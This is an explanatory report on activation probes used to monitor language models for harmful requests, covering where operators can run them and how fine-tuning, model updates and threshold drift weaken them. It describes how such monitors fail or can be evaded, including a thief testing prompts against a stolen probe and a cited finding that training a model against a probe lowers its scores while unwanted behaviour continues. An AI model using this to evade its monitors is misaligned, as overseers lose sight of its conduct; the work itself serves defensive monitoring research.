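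Someone turned away from a leading closed model has to use a different one, which may be less capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. A probe on a closed model may therefore delay access to comparable help without a probe, but not necessarily by much.

Some attackers can't avoid a probe by running their own copy of the model. Suppose a bank builds an assistant on an open model and lets it read customer accounts. A criminal who wants those accounts has to attack the bank's installation, because a private copy of the model can't access them. A probe that detects malicious instructions hidden in the documents the assistant reads, like the one in vLLM Hook's example, could therefore provide real protection even though the weights are public. Probes could also help users who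 aren't trying to misuse the model. If somebody in distress asks a company's chatbot about self-harm, a probe's alarm can bring in a person or change the answer, and that user may not think to look for an unmonitored version.

### Probes on open models when the operator wants them

Operators of open models have the weights, so they can record activations and train their own probes without waiting for the developer to publish one. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) did this with three open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. They left each model unchanged and trained probes on public datasets of labelled prompts.

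Their probes read every layer and every token. First, the probe combines all the token vectors within each layer into one summary vector. It then combines the layer summaries into a single vector, which a linear classifier scores. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried three ways of combining vectors. The simplest takes an average or a maximum. A second, which they call a scoring gate, learns how much weight to give each vector x_i:

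s_i = tanh(w·x_i), α_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j), v = Σ α_i x_i.

Here s_i is the vector's importance score, α_i is its share of the total weight, and v is the combined vector. The third and largest design has up to 35 million trainable parameters and uses self-attention, which transformers also use to combine information from different tokens.

The researchers report F1, which combines the detection rate D with the precision P (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) as F1 = 2PD / (P + D). On ToxicChat, a collection of about 10,000 real prompts labelled for toxicity and jailbreaks, the self-attention probe scored 84.5% on Llama, 86.2% on GPT-OSS and 83.8% on Qwen. A separate classifier with 780 million parameters scored 82.2%. On WildGuardMix, a larger and more varied collection, the Llama probe scored 88.6%, almost the same as the 88.9% of WildGuard, a separate 7-billion-parameter model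 made for this task.

These tests used prompts from the same collections as the training data. A harder test was to train the Llama probes on WildGuardMix and apply them to ToxicChat. The table gives the scores from this harder test, with the time and memory needed to process a prompt with Llama-3.2-3B and produce one token.

| Setup | F1 on ToxicChat after training on other data | Time per request | Peak GPU memory |
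|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | – | 26.4 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With simple pooling probe | 53.3% | 29.7 ms | 6.5 GB |
| With scoring gate | 64.8% | 30.9 ms | 6.7 GB |
| With self-attention probe | 72.9% | 40.3 ms | 7.0 GB |
| With WildGuard as a separate model | 70.8% | 100.3 ms | 21.1 GB |

The best probe did about as well as WildGuard while using a third of the memory. The accuracy comparison is rough because the classifiers had different training data. The probe would also save a smaller share of the total time in ordinary use, where the model writes hundreds of tokens instead of one. The memory savings would remain, and could matter to a small company with a single GPU.

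A probe with this accuracy could still raise mostly false alarms where harmful requests are rare. Suppose a test contains 90 harmful and 910 harmless requests, and a probe flags 80 of the harmful ones and 20 of the harmless ones. Its F1 is 84.2%, close to the Llama result. On a service where one request in a thousand is harmful, the same error rates would produce about 25 false alarms for every correct one. An operator could use such a probe as the first stage of a cascade, but it would be a poor basis for blocking users automatically.

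The scoring gate would also work poorly on long prompts, as Google's ordinary attention probe did. Because tanh keeps every s_i between −1 and 1, one token can get at most e² (about 7.4) times the weight of another. A harmful passage of 60 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 would get at most 0.05% of the weight in any layer's summary. The speed test used prompts of at most 512 tokens, and Meyoyan and Del Corro name longer inputs as a limitation. They also warn that probes may fail silently on new kinds of harm or new jailbreaks.

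Still, the study is good evidence that public weights don't prevent a probe from working. It found useful probes for all three models, which have different architectures and come from different companies. The study covered toxicity and general safety categories, so it is weaker evidence about detecting expert requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons.

### Customers of closed services usually can't build a probe

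Open weights are an advantage for a company that wants its own probe. Dombrowski and colleagues note that users of closed-weight models can't access the models' internal states, so a bank that uses one over the internet can't train a probe for it.

Service providers also withhold internal records simpler than activations. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network, called experts. A log of the active experts would reveal much less than the full activations. Ansari found that none of the four services reviewed, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, gave customers such a log, although the models produce this information every time they run.

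The bank can put a text classifier around the closed model or rely on whatever safeguards the provider runs. But the provider's probe may be trained to detect weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the bank worries about employees asking for help with insider trading. With an open model on its own servers, the bank could train a probe to detect those requests. Open weights therefore make it easier for operators to have a probe that suits them, although they make it harder for the developer to impose one on everyone.

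### Hosts that can't easily prove what they run

Many people use open models through hosting companies, so these companies are well placed to run probes. Tse and colleagues regard the platforms that distribute models and the businesses that deploy them as the main remaining places to check customers and monitor usage after the weights are released. Hosts largely decide for themselves whether to do this work. Running a probe takes engineering time, false alarms annoy paying customers, and some customers choose a host because it promises not to inspect their requests.

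Outsiders would also find it hard to check a host's claim that it runs a probe. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing third-party hosts as an open problem. Its method sends the same prompts to a service many times and compares the distribution of answers with a reference, which can reveal that the host is serving a degraded version of the model. A probe that only reads activations doesn't change the answers to harmless prompts, so such a comparison wouldn't detect it.

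An auditor could send requests that should trigger the alarm and see whether the host blocks them. A block would show that some safeguard exists, but the auditor couldn't tell whether a probe, a text filter or the model's own refusal training caused it. If the host logs alarms for later review without blocking anything, the auditor would see no sign of them. Attestation, in which secure hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, might offer better evidence.

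### Closed weights on other people's premises

Developers of closed models sometimes let other companies host them, as Anthropic does with some Claude models on Google Cloud. For outside models that it designates as "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days to monitor abuse. Although these logs contain text, not activations, anyone with the weights and the exact prompt format could run a stored conversation through the model again and apply a probe to the resulting activations. This wouldn't stop the original answer, but it could help investigators find abuse that an earlier probe had missed.

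Developers have less control when the model runs in a customer's own building. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), Google made an air-gapped version of its Gemini models, cut off from outside networks, generally available in August 2025 for companies and governments to run in their own data centres. Google could in principle include a probe in the installed software, but it couldn't use the network to receive alarms or to send a new threshold when attackers adapted. Somebody at the site would have to read the alarms, act on them and install the updates.

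The probe could work well if the customer is worried about its own employees. A ministry that wants to catch staff misusing the model, for example, has good reason to keep the probe running. If the ministry itself might misuse the model, the developer has to rely on technical controls that the ministry can't disable or on the terms of a contract.

Two agreements with the US military show how much such terms can differ. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's models will run only in the cloud, not on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can update its classifiers. It does not say whether these include activation probes, but the arrangement would allow them.

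Google's agreement, two months later, reportedly gives the customer more say. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had tried to prevent the deal, described Google's terms similarly in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Neither account specifies which filters Google might change, but if they included a probe, the customer could ask Google to weaken it or switch it off without obtaining the weights.

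In the extreme case, someone steals the model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would get a model that may be more capable than any open one, and would face none of the commercial or reputational pressures that encourage companies to use safeguards. A thief who also took the probe would mainly use it to test which prompts get past the developer's live service. Even government oversight of whoever runs the model might not help, since Ansari rates none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself.

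### Who is harmed by omission and who by misfit

Leaving out the probe mainly benefits people who intend harm and control their own server. An honest private user loses little without it, since someone who uses a model to summarise recipes doesn't need an alarm for cyberattacks. If honest operators leave it out because they don't know about it or because installing it is too much trouble, publishing the probe and improving serving software can help, but neither will persuade someone who doesn't want to be monitored.

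A mismatch between the probe and the model mainly harms operators who want to use the probe. For example, a hospital might download an open model, fine-tune it on medical notes and keep the developer's probe at its original threshold. Fine-tuning might change the model's activations so that ordinary questions about opioid doses score above the threshold and doctors keep getting blocked. Or it might lower scores overall, and the probe might miss a request it would have caught before. A malicious operator has little reason to cause a mismatch, because leaving the probe out is easier. The exception is a customer who fine-tunes a model on the provider's servers and can't remove the probe.

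Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove controls inside a model, while controls in the surrounding platform can persist. A probe's code persists even if its scores have stopped making sense. The hospital's software would show no error, because the fine-tuned model's vectors have the same length as before, so the probe can still multiply them by its old coefficients and produce scores between 0 and 1. The hospital would have to test the probe on labelled requests to find out whether the scores were still meaningful.

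## How fine-tuning changes the activations a probe reads

If a hospital fine-tunes a model but keeps the developer's probe, the probe's coefficients are still fitted to the original model. Whether the probe still works depends on how fine-tuning has shifted the activations for harmful prompts relative to those for harmless prompts along the direction the probe reads.

### Shift, rotation and loss of signal

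Each activation can be treated as a point in space, with harmful and harmless prompts forming two partly overlapping clouds. If w is the direction the probe reads and Δ is the vector from the centre of the harmless cloud to the centre of the harmful one, harmful prompts score w·Δ higher on average. The separation, d, is this gap divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each cloud.

A shift moves both clouds by the same vector. This changes every score by the same amount, so the AUC stays the same even if the old threshold no longer works. A rotation turns Δ away from w. The clouds may be as far apart as before, but less of the distance lies along w, so the probe ranks prompts less accurately. Signal is lost when the clouds move closer together or spread out, so that they overlap more whichever direction a probe reads.

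Tsatsos derives how much a pure rotation should cost. Suppose both clouds are round and equally wide, with bell-shaped (Gaussian) scores. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d = √2 × 1.28 = 1.81. If fine-tuning rotates Δ by an angle θ without changing its length, the probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. After a 30° rotation, that is 0.87 × 1.81, or 1.57, and the AUC is about 0.87.

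| Rotation | Share of separation kept | AUC if it was 0.90 | AUC if it was 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Small rotations reduce a probe's separation only slightly because the cosine of the angle falls slowly at first. A very good probe can lose half its separation and still have a fairly high AUC, so equal changes in AUC don't correspond to equal losses of separation.

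The angle can also exaggerate the damage. Suppose w = (1, 0) and fine-tuning changes Δ from (1, 0) to (1, 0.7). The angle between the old and new Δ is 35°, but w·Δ is still 1. If the spread along w hasn't changed, the old probe separates the clouds as well as before. The clouds have moved further apart in a direction the old probe doesn't read, and a new probe could use that extra separation.

Researchers can distinguish rotation from lost signal by training a new probe on the updated model. For example, a probe's AUC might fall from 0.95 to 0.80 after fine-tuning. If a new probe gets 0.94, the information is still there and the old probe is reading the wrong direction. If the new probe gets only 0.82, most of the drop comes from lost signal, at least in the form a linear probe can read.

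### Frozen probes after routine updates

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often ordinary updates damage frozen probes. Duan trained linear probes on activations from two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The probes classified four properties of a prompt: whether it was harmful, contained personal information, described a high-stakes situation, and was unsafe or merely sounded unsafe. Each probe read the last token of the formatted prompt at one of six layers.

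Duan then applied 12 kinds of update to the models and ran the same probes again. Five updates were forms of quantisation. Three were LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information from text. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a safety adapter made with QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a model already stored in 4 bits.

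With five training samples for each probe, the design had 2 × 4 × 12 × 6 × 5 = 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three kinds of quantised model were unavailable for Gemma, leaving 2,520.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation with a common library | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Other quantisation of the weights | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
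| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation did little harm, probably because, unlike fine-tuning, it is meant to store the same model in less space. Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the adapter was merged, so the failures come from the change to the model's calculations, not from how the operator serves the adapter.

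QLoRA looks worse than LoRA, but the training subject may account for some of the difference. The only QLoRA adapter was trained on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures are averages across three subjects. In a smaller follow-up, the harmful-request probes degraded mainly with safety-related adapters.

The four properties gave very different results. These figures cover all updates, including quantisation:

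| Property | Median AUC before update | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe, or only sounds unsafe | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

Part of this spread comes from the AUC scale. Under the Gaussian formula, the same 45° rotation would lower the AUC of the unsafe-request probe by 0.035 and that of the personal-information probe by 0.082, so only the second would cross Duan's 0.05 line. Converted into separation, the median changes show that the personal-information probes kept roughly 69% of their separation and the other three kept between 88% and 92%, so only the personal-information probes stand out as fragile.

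Duan suggests that the personal-information probes depend on fine details of the text, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad idea such as harm. Duan also suggests that an adapter trained to remove personal information changes what these probes read. This second explanation can't be the main one, because in the follow-up the probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under all three adapters tested, including those trained on safety data.

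In most of these failures, the information was still in the model. Duan trained new probes in 42 of the cells, and the median new probe recovered 98.1% of the lost AUC. This suggests that fine-tuning rotated the signal rather than removing it. Duan also repaired stale probes without new labels.

A small loss of AUC can still matter when false positives must be kept low. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detection rate of the harmful-request probes fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although their median AUC fell by only 0.024. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's answers lost more AUC than those that read prompts (0.082 compared with 0.030). This is a concern for services like Anthropic's, whose probe scores answers as the model writes them.

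### Probes that survived heavier training

Tsatsos tested much larger changes and found much less damage. The four base models had been trained on general text but not yet as chat assistants. For each one, the developer had made a chat version, and the company DeepSeek had made a reasoning model by distillation, training the base model on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek's own stronger model.

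The prompts came from XSTest, a test suite that pairs safe requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", with unsafe ones containing the same alarming words. Tsatsos always tested the probes on kinds of prompts that weren't in their training data.

| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled model: rotation, AUC | Chat model: rotation, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9°, 0.875 | 33.6°, 0.872 |
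| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1°, 0.897 | 24.2°, 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2°, 0.903 | 17.4°, 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5°, 0.942 | 17.1°, 0.938 |

The angle by which distillation rotated the safety direction did not predict the change in AUC. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts.

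The old probes lost less separation than the pure-rotation formula predicts. A new probe trained on the distilled Qwen2.5-Math model reached an AUC of 0.881. If a 35° rotation had been the only change, the old probe would have scored about 0.83, but it scored 0.875. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the available separation, compared with the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. This fits the example in which Δ grows in a direction the probe doesn't read, and the finding that a new probe did better on every later model than the original probe did on the base model. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from four model families, and the chat models didn't consistently show the same pattern.

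The evidence for the transfer itself is stronger. On a separate set of 1,974 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse too much, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053. These results make it hard to argue that fine-tuning breaks probes in general, since distillation changes a model far more than a small adapter usually does.

### Why the position of the probe matters

The two studies used activations from different tokens. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt, without a chat format. Duan used the activations at the last token of the chat-formatted prompt, which is normally part of the marker for the start of the model's answer.

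Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared the end of the user's request with the end of the prompt format in the same models. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data: general instructions, code, maths problems and medical questions. They repeated runs and used different training methods, producing 138 fine-tuned models. Refusals weakened in 84 of them, meaning the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points.

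The researchers trained linear probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. The table gives the median share of the original separation that the probes kept.

| Token the probe reads | Models that kept refusing | Models whose refusals weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Last token of the prompt format | 0.87 | 0.38 |

The probe worked as well after fine-tuning as before when it read activations at the end of the request. This was true in every model, even one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The activations there had moved, typically by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages in models whose refusals weakened, but harmful and harmless requests stayed separated along the probe's direction. At the end of the prompt format, the activations for harmful requests moved towards the harmless side,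 while those for harmless requests stayed where they were.

Llama-3.1-8B originally refused a test request for instructions on how to rob a bank. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the request scored 1.02 at the end of the prompt format. After 200 steps of training on general instructions, the score fell to 0.52 and the model began listing steps. After the same amount of training on maths problems, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

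A likely reason is that the model computes the first token of its answer at the end of the prompt format, so the activation there reflects what the model is about to do as well as what the user asked. Fine-tuning trains the model on answers, so it changes this position more. Even a probe for request length, which has nothing to do with harm, kept only 58% to 72% of its separation at this position.

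A probe at the end of the prompt format gets weaker in the models that have stopped refusing, so it tends to fail when refusal training does, which makes it less useful as a backup. Cao and colleagues found a correlation of −0.87 between the rise in harmful answers and the share of separation the probe kept. A probe at the end of the request avoids this problem, at least for short, direct requests like the ones they tested.

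The position can also explain much of the damage that Duan found. About the same loss of separation would look negligible in Cao and colleagues' study and severe in Duan's, because Cao and colleagues' harmful and harmless requests were easy to tell apart. Their original probes ranked the requests perfectly at the end of the prompt format, and the AUC there never fell below 0.981 after fine-tuning. Duan's harmful-request probes started at an AUC of 0.946. The Gaussian formula gives an AUC of 0.92 if they kept 87% of their separation and 0.73 if they kept only 38%.

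### Other reasons the results differ

The results also depend on the prompts. Duan's fourth probe used XSTest, the same suite Tsatsos used, and its AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only 7.9% of cells, so the two studies largely agree on their shared data. Duan calls this probe the "refusal-compliance" monitor, but its labels describe the prompts, not whether the model refuses them. Its stability therefore doesn't show that a probe for the model's own behaviour would also be stable.

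Probes that detect a model's behaviour may be more fragile than those that detect properties of the prompt. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six chat models, using unlabelled sentences to match one model's activations to another's. For properties of the prompt, probes based on the difference between class averages kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUC. For sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user, the AUC of these probes fell from 0.78 to 0.71, and that of logistic-regression probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62. Sycophancy probes are harder to transfer partly because the correct label depends on the model. A prompt that makes one model give in to the user may not affect another, and the same could be true of one model before and after fine-tuning.

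Duan's failure rates may be higher than an operator would see, because Duan gave six fixed layers equal weight. An operator would do what Tsatsos did and select the layer that worked best on training prompts. Failure in 43% of Duan's cells therefore doesn't mean that 43% of deployed probes would fail.

The model a probe was trained on may matter more than the amount of later training. A probe trained on a base model can't depend on patterns that appear only when a developer teaches the model to refuse. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that new probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.907 to 0.944 in three base models and 0.946 to 0.976 in their chat versions. Most of the separation is therefore present before safety training, and later training may create little pressure to remove it.

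Lee and colleagues also trained six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which almost eliminated their refusals. Frozen probes still had AUCs between 0.750 and 0.995, although their original thresholds often failed. These AUCs were measured on the same prompts used to train the probes, which inflates them. On new prompts, the AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.824 to 0.942. The harmful fine-tuning therefore removed refusals much more thoroughly than it removed the information a probe needs.

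### A surviving probe may read the wrong thing

A probe can keep working after a model update because it detects little more than the wording of the prompt. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven chat models to distinguish harmful instructions from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On harmful prompts from other datasets, they detected only 0% to 30.5% of the requests in one collection and 0.4% to 43.4% in another.

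The researchers tested what the probes had learned by replacing the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones and keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these altered requests as harmless. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to between 83% and 100%. Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

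When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly, so they contained better information than the probes used. The probes had learned from narrow examples whose wording gave away the answer. Training on prompts with matched wording can help. Tsatsos found that probes trained this way had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier.

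The probes' advantage was smaller on OR-Bench, where the text classifier scored 0.640 and the probes between 0.669 and 0.840. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. They flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions, so the false positives are mainly requests on sensitive subjects. Such requests could be a large share of the hospital's ordinary traffic.

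Retraining a probe after fine-tuning won't correct this kind of error if the developer uses the same narrow examples again. A probe's stability under fine-tuning is also weak evidence of its quality. A probe that detects alarming words could easily keep its AUC, because fine-tuning doesn't change the words in the prompt.

### Continued training and lost information

Fine-tuning is usually a short, separate run, but developers may also keep training a model for much longer. Two studies suggest that frozen probes can become far worse after this longer training.

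Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small transformers on artificial stories, so the information each activation could contain was known exactly. After 1,500 further training steps, probes that had worked on the original models performed close to chance. A linear transformation plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored the probes' performance, which shows that the information had survived. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance because the activations had also stretched in some directions.

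These models had only eight layers and were still learning their task, so 1,500 steps could change them much more than a light fine-tune changes a finished chat model. The experiment shows what can happen to a frozen probe, but gives little evidence of how often it happens in deployed services.

Dingeto also found that activations can lose the information itself. In one experiment, extra training objectives made the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model, record whether certain words had appeared in recent text. Newly trained probes could detect the words with an AUC of about 0.99. When Dingeto removed the extra objectives and continued training, new probes reached only about 0.84 after 250 steps and 0.80 after 2,000, close to the 0.78 for a model never trained with those objectives. Removing a training objective can therefore erase information that the model kept only because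 of it. Information about harmfulness is probably less vulnerable, since base models represent it without special training.

The evidence from a larger model is less clear. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code. Their probes identified which label in a prompt belonged to a given item. A frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Retraining the probes at each stage recovered only about half of that loss, leaving accuracy at 0.792.

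Some of the information may have disappeared, or it may have moved into a form that the new probes couldn't read. Ravulapalli and Chadha don't separate these possibilities, and in another test on the same kind of training, they found no clear decline in retrained probes. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always change activations much. In a preliminary test, Tsatsos found that it had hardly changed some models' activations, and the old probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

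These changes were all side effects of training for other purposes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a developer trains a model against a frozen probe, the probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### How often fine-tuning invalidates a probe

Fine-tuning usually made probes that detect harmful requests worse, but seldom useless. Based on rates calculated from Duan's totals for the fine-tuned models alone, these probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in about half of the cells, but fell below 0.70 in only about 6%. "Invalidated by fine-tuning" is therefore too strong for most of these probes, if it means that they can no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

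Fine-tuning degraded the personal-information probes most and the XSTest probes least. Scores for the personal-information probes fell by 0.05 or more in at least 82% of fine-tuned cells and ended below 0.70 in about 43%. Scores for the XSTest probes fell that much in 8% to 12% of fine-tuned cells and never dropped below 0.70.

These rates come from two fairly small models and one choice of token to probe. A harmful-request probe that reads the end of the request might do much better, as it did in all 138 of Cao and colleagues' models. But none of the models in these fine-tuning studies had more than 32 billion parameters, and the prompts were mostly short, so the results may not carry over to the windowed and multi-layer probes that Google and Anthropic developed for their much longer conversations.

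An operator can't safely judge the risk from the subject of the training data. Training on maths problems left refusals almost intact in most of Cao and colleagues' models, but in OLMo-2-13B it raised the rate of harmful answers by 23 to 35 percentage points and caused some of the largest losses at the end of the prompt format. In 4 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, refusals weakened by 10 points or more with some random seeds but not with others.

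Operators with many probes can at least choose which to test first. Duan trained a predictor on information available before an update's effects are known, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, the predictor identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large losses than simpler methods. Duan recommends using it to set priorities, not to replace testing the updated model.

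## Setting the alarm threshold again after a model update

After a model update, a probe can still rank prompts as well as it did before but be useless as an alarm, because the old threshold no longer fits its new scores.

Suppose a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless prompts and on 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and 75% of the harmful ones. The AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98.

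If an update adds 1 to every score, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. The false-positive rate rises to about 9%, so a service with a million harmless requests a day would get roughly 82,000 extra false alarms daily. If the update subtracts 1 instead, false alarms almost disappear, but the detection rate falls to 37%. The lower detection rate may be harder to notice, because an operator could think alarms dropped because users are behaving better.

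| What the update does | False positives at 2.33 | Detection at 2.33 | AUC | Detection after resetting the threshold to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 75% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Raises all scores by 1 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Lowers all scores by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 | 75% |
| Lowers only harmful scores by 1 | 1% | 37% | 0.92 | 37% |

In the last row, the signal has weakened, so the two groups overlap more. Detection is as low as in the row above, but here a new threshold can't restore it.

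Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, simulated both faults with artificial scores. A shift left the AUC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to chance. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weaker signal. To tell the faults apart, Varshney recommends comparing scores for the same prompts before and after the update. If the scores have only shifted, every score will have changed by the same amount.

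### Thresholds after 16 public updates

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how real updates affect thresholds. They used 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each pair had an earlier and a later version, such as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the earlier version, they trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They applied the same probe and threshold to the later version. They tested two pairs on two datasets and the rest on one, which gave 18 results. The table shows six of them.

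| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Detection rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | × 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | × 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | × 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
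| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | × 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training stage | × 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's figure is higher than the ratio of these two numbers because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) The detection rate also rose, so the probe still recognised harmful prompts but flagged far too many harmless ones. The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect and halved the detection rate.

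Shire and Kim count a threshold as failed if the false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half. By this definition, 11 of the 18 thresholds failed, 10 of them with too many false alarms. Yet the AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Duan's criteria, a fall in AUC of 0.05 or a final AUC below 0.70, wouldn't have flagged any of the 18.

The failure rate of 11 out of 18 probably overstates the risk for a service that already runs a chat model. Eight of the failures were among the nine results for updates to base models, most of which turned the base model into a chat assistant. Only three thresholds failed in the other nine results, which mostly concern models that already had chat training. In two of those three cases, the prompt format changed along with the weights. The third was the Mistral-7B-Instruct update, which also changed the model's settings for handling long texts.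 Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study that also found smaller threshold shifts in models that already had chat training.

The target rate matters too. With thresholds set for 5% false positives, 6 of the 18 failed. In the bell-curve example, a shift of +1 multiplies a 5% false-positive rate by about 5, a 1% rate by about 9, and a 0.1% rate by about 18. A small upward shift therefore does the most harm to operators who can tolerate very few false alarms.

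The topic of the fine-tuning data also made a large difference. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B v0.1 on general instructions or on one of two safety datasets. After general training, the false-positive rate was typically off target by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 across the layers they tested. After training on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the factor was about 5 to 10. The other safety dataset had a similar effect, but it contained some of the test prompts, so that result is weaker evidence.

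Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. If a hospital fine-tunes its model to be more cautious, the probe might therefore also block more of its doctors' questions. The errors were largest after only 25 training steps, so a short fine-tune isn't necessarily safe. These results come from one model, with a single training run for each dataset.

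### A check that needs no labels

Shire and Kim propose a way to detect such failures without labelling anything new. The operator keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold T and runs them through the updated model. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

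R = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Φ̄(z) is the share of a standard bell curve above z. The check raises a warning if R is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the example with a shift of +1, R is about 0.092/0.0099, or 9.3.

The formula includes the standard deviation because updates can spread scores out as well as shift them. If the harmless scores in the example stayed centred on 0 but their standard deviation grew to 1.3, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.7%. Changes in the mean and standard deviation together explained the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 combinations of update and layer. The change in the mean alone did so in 73%.

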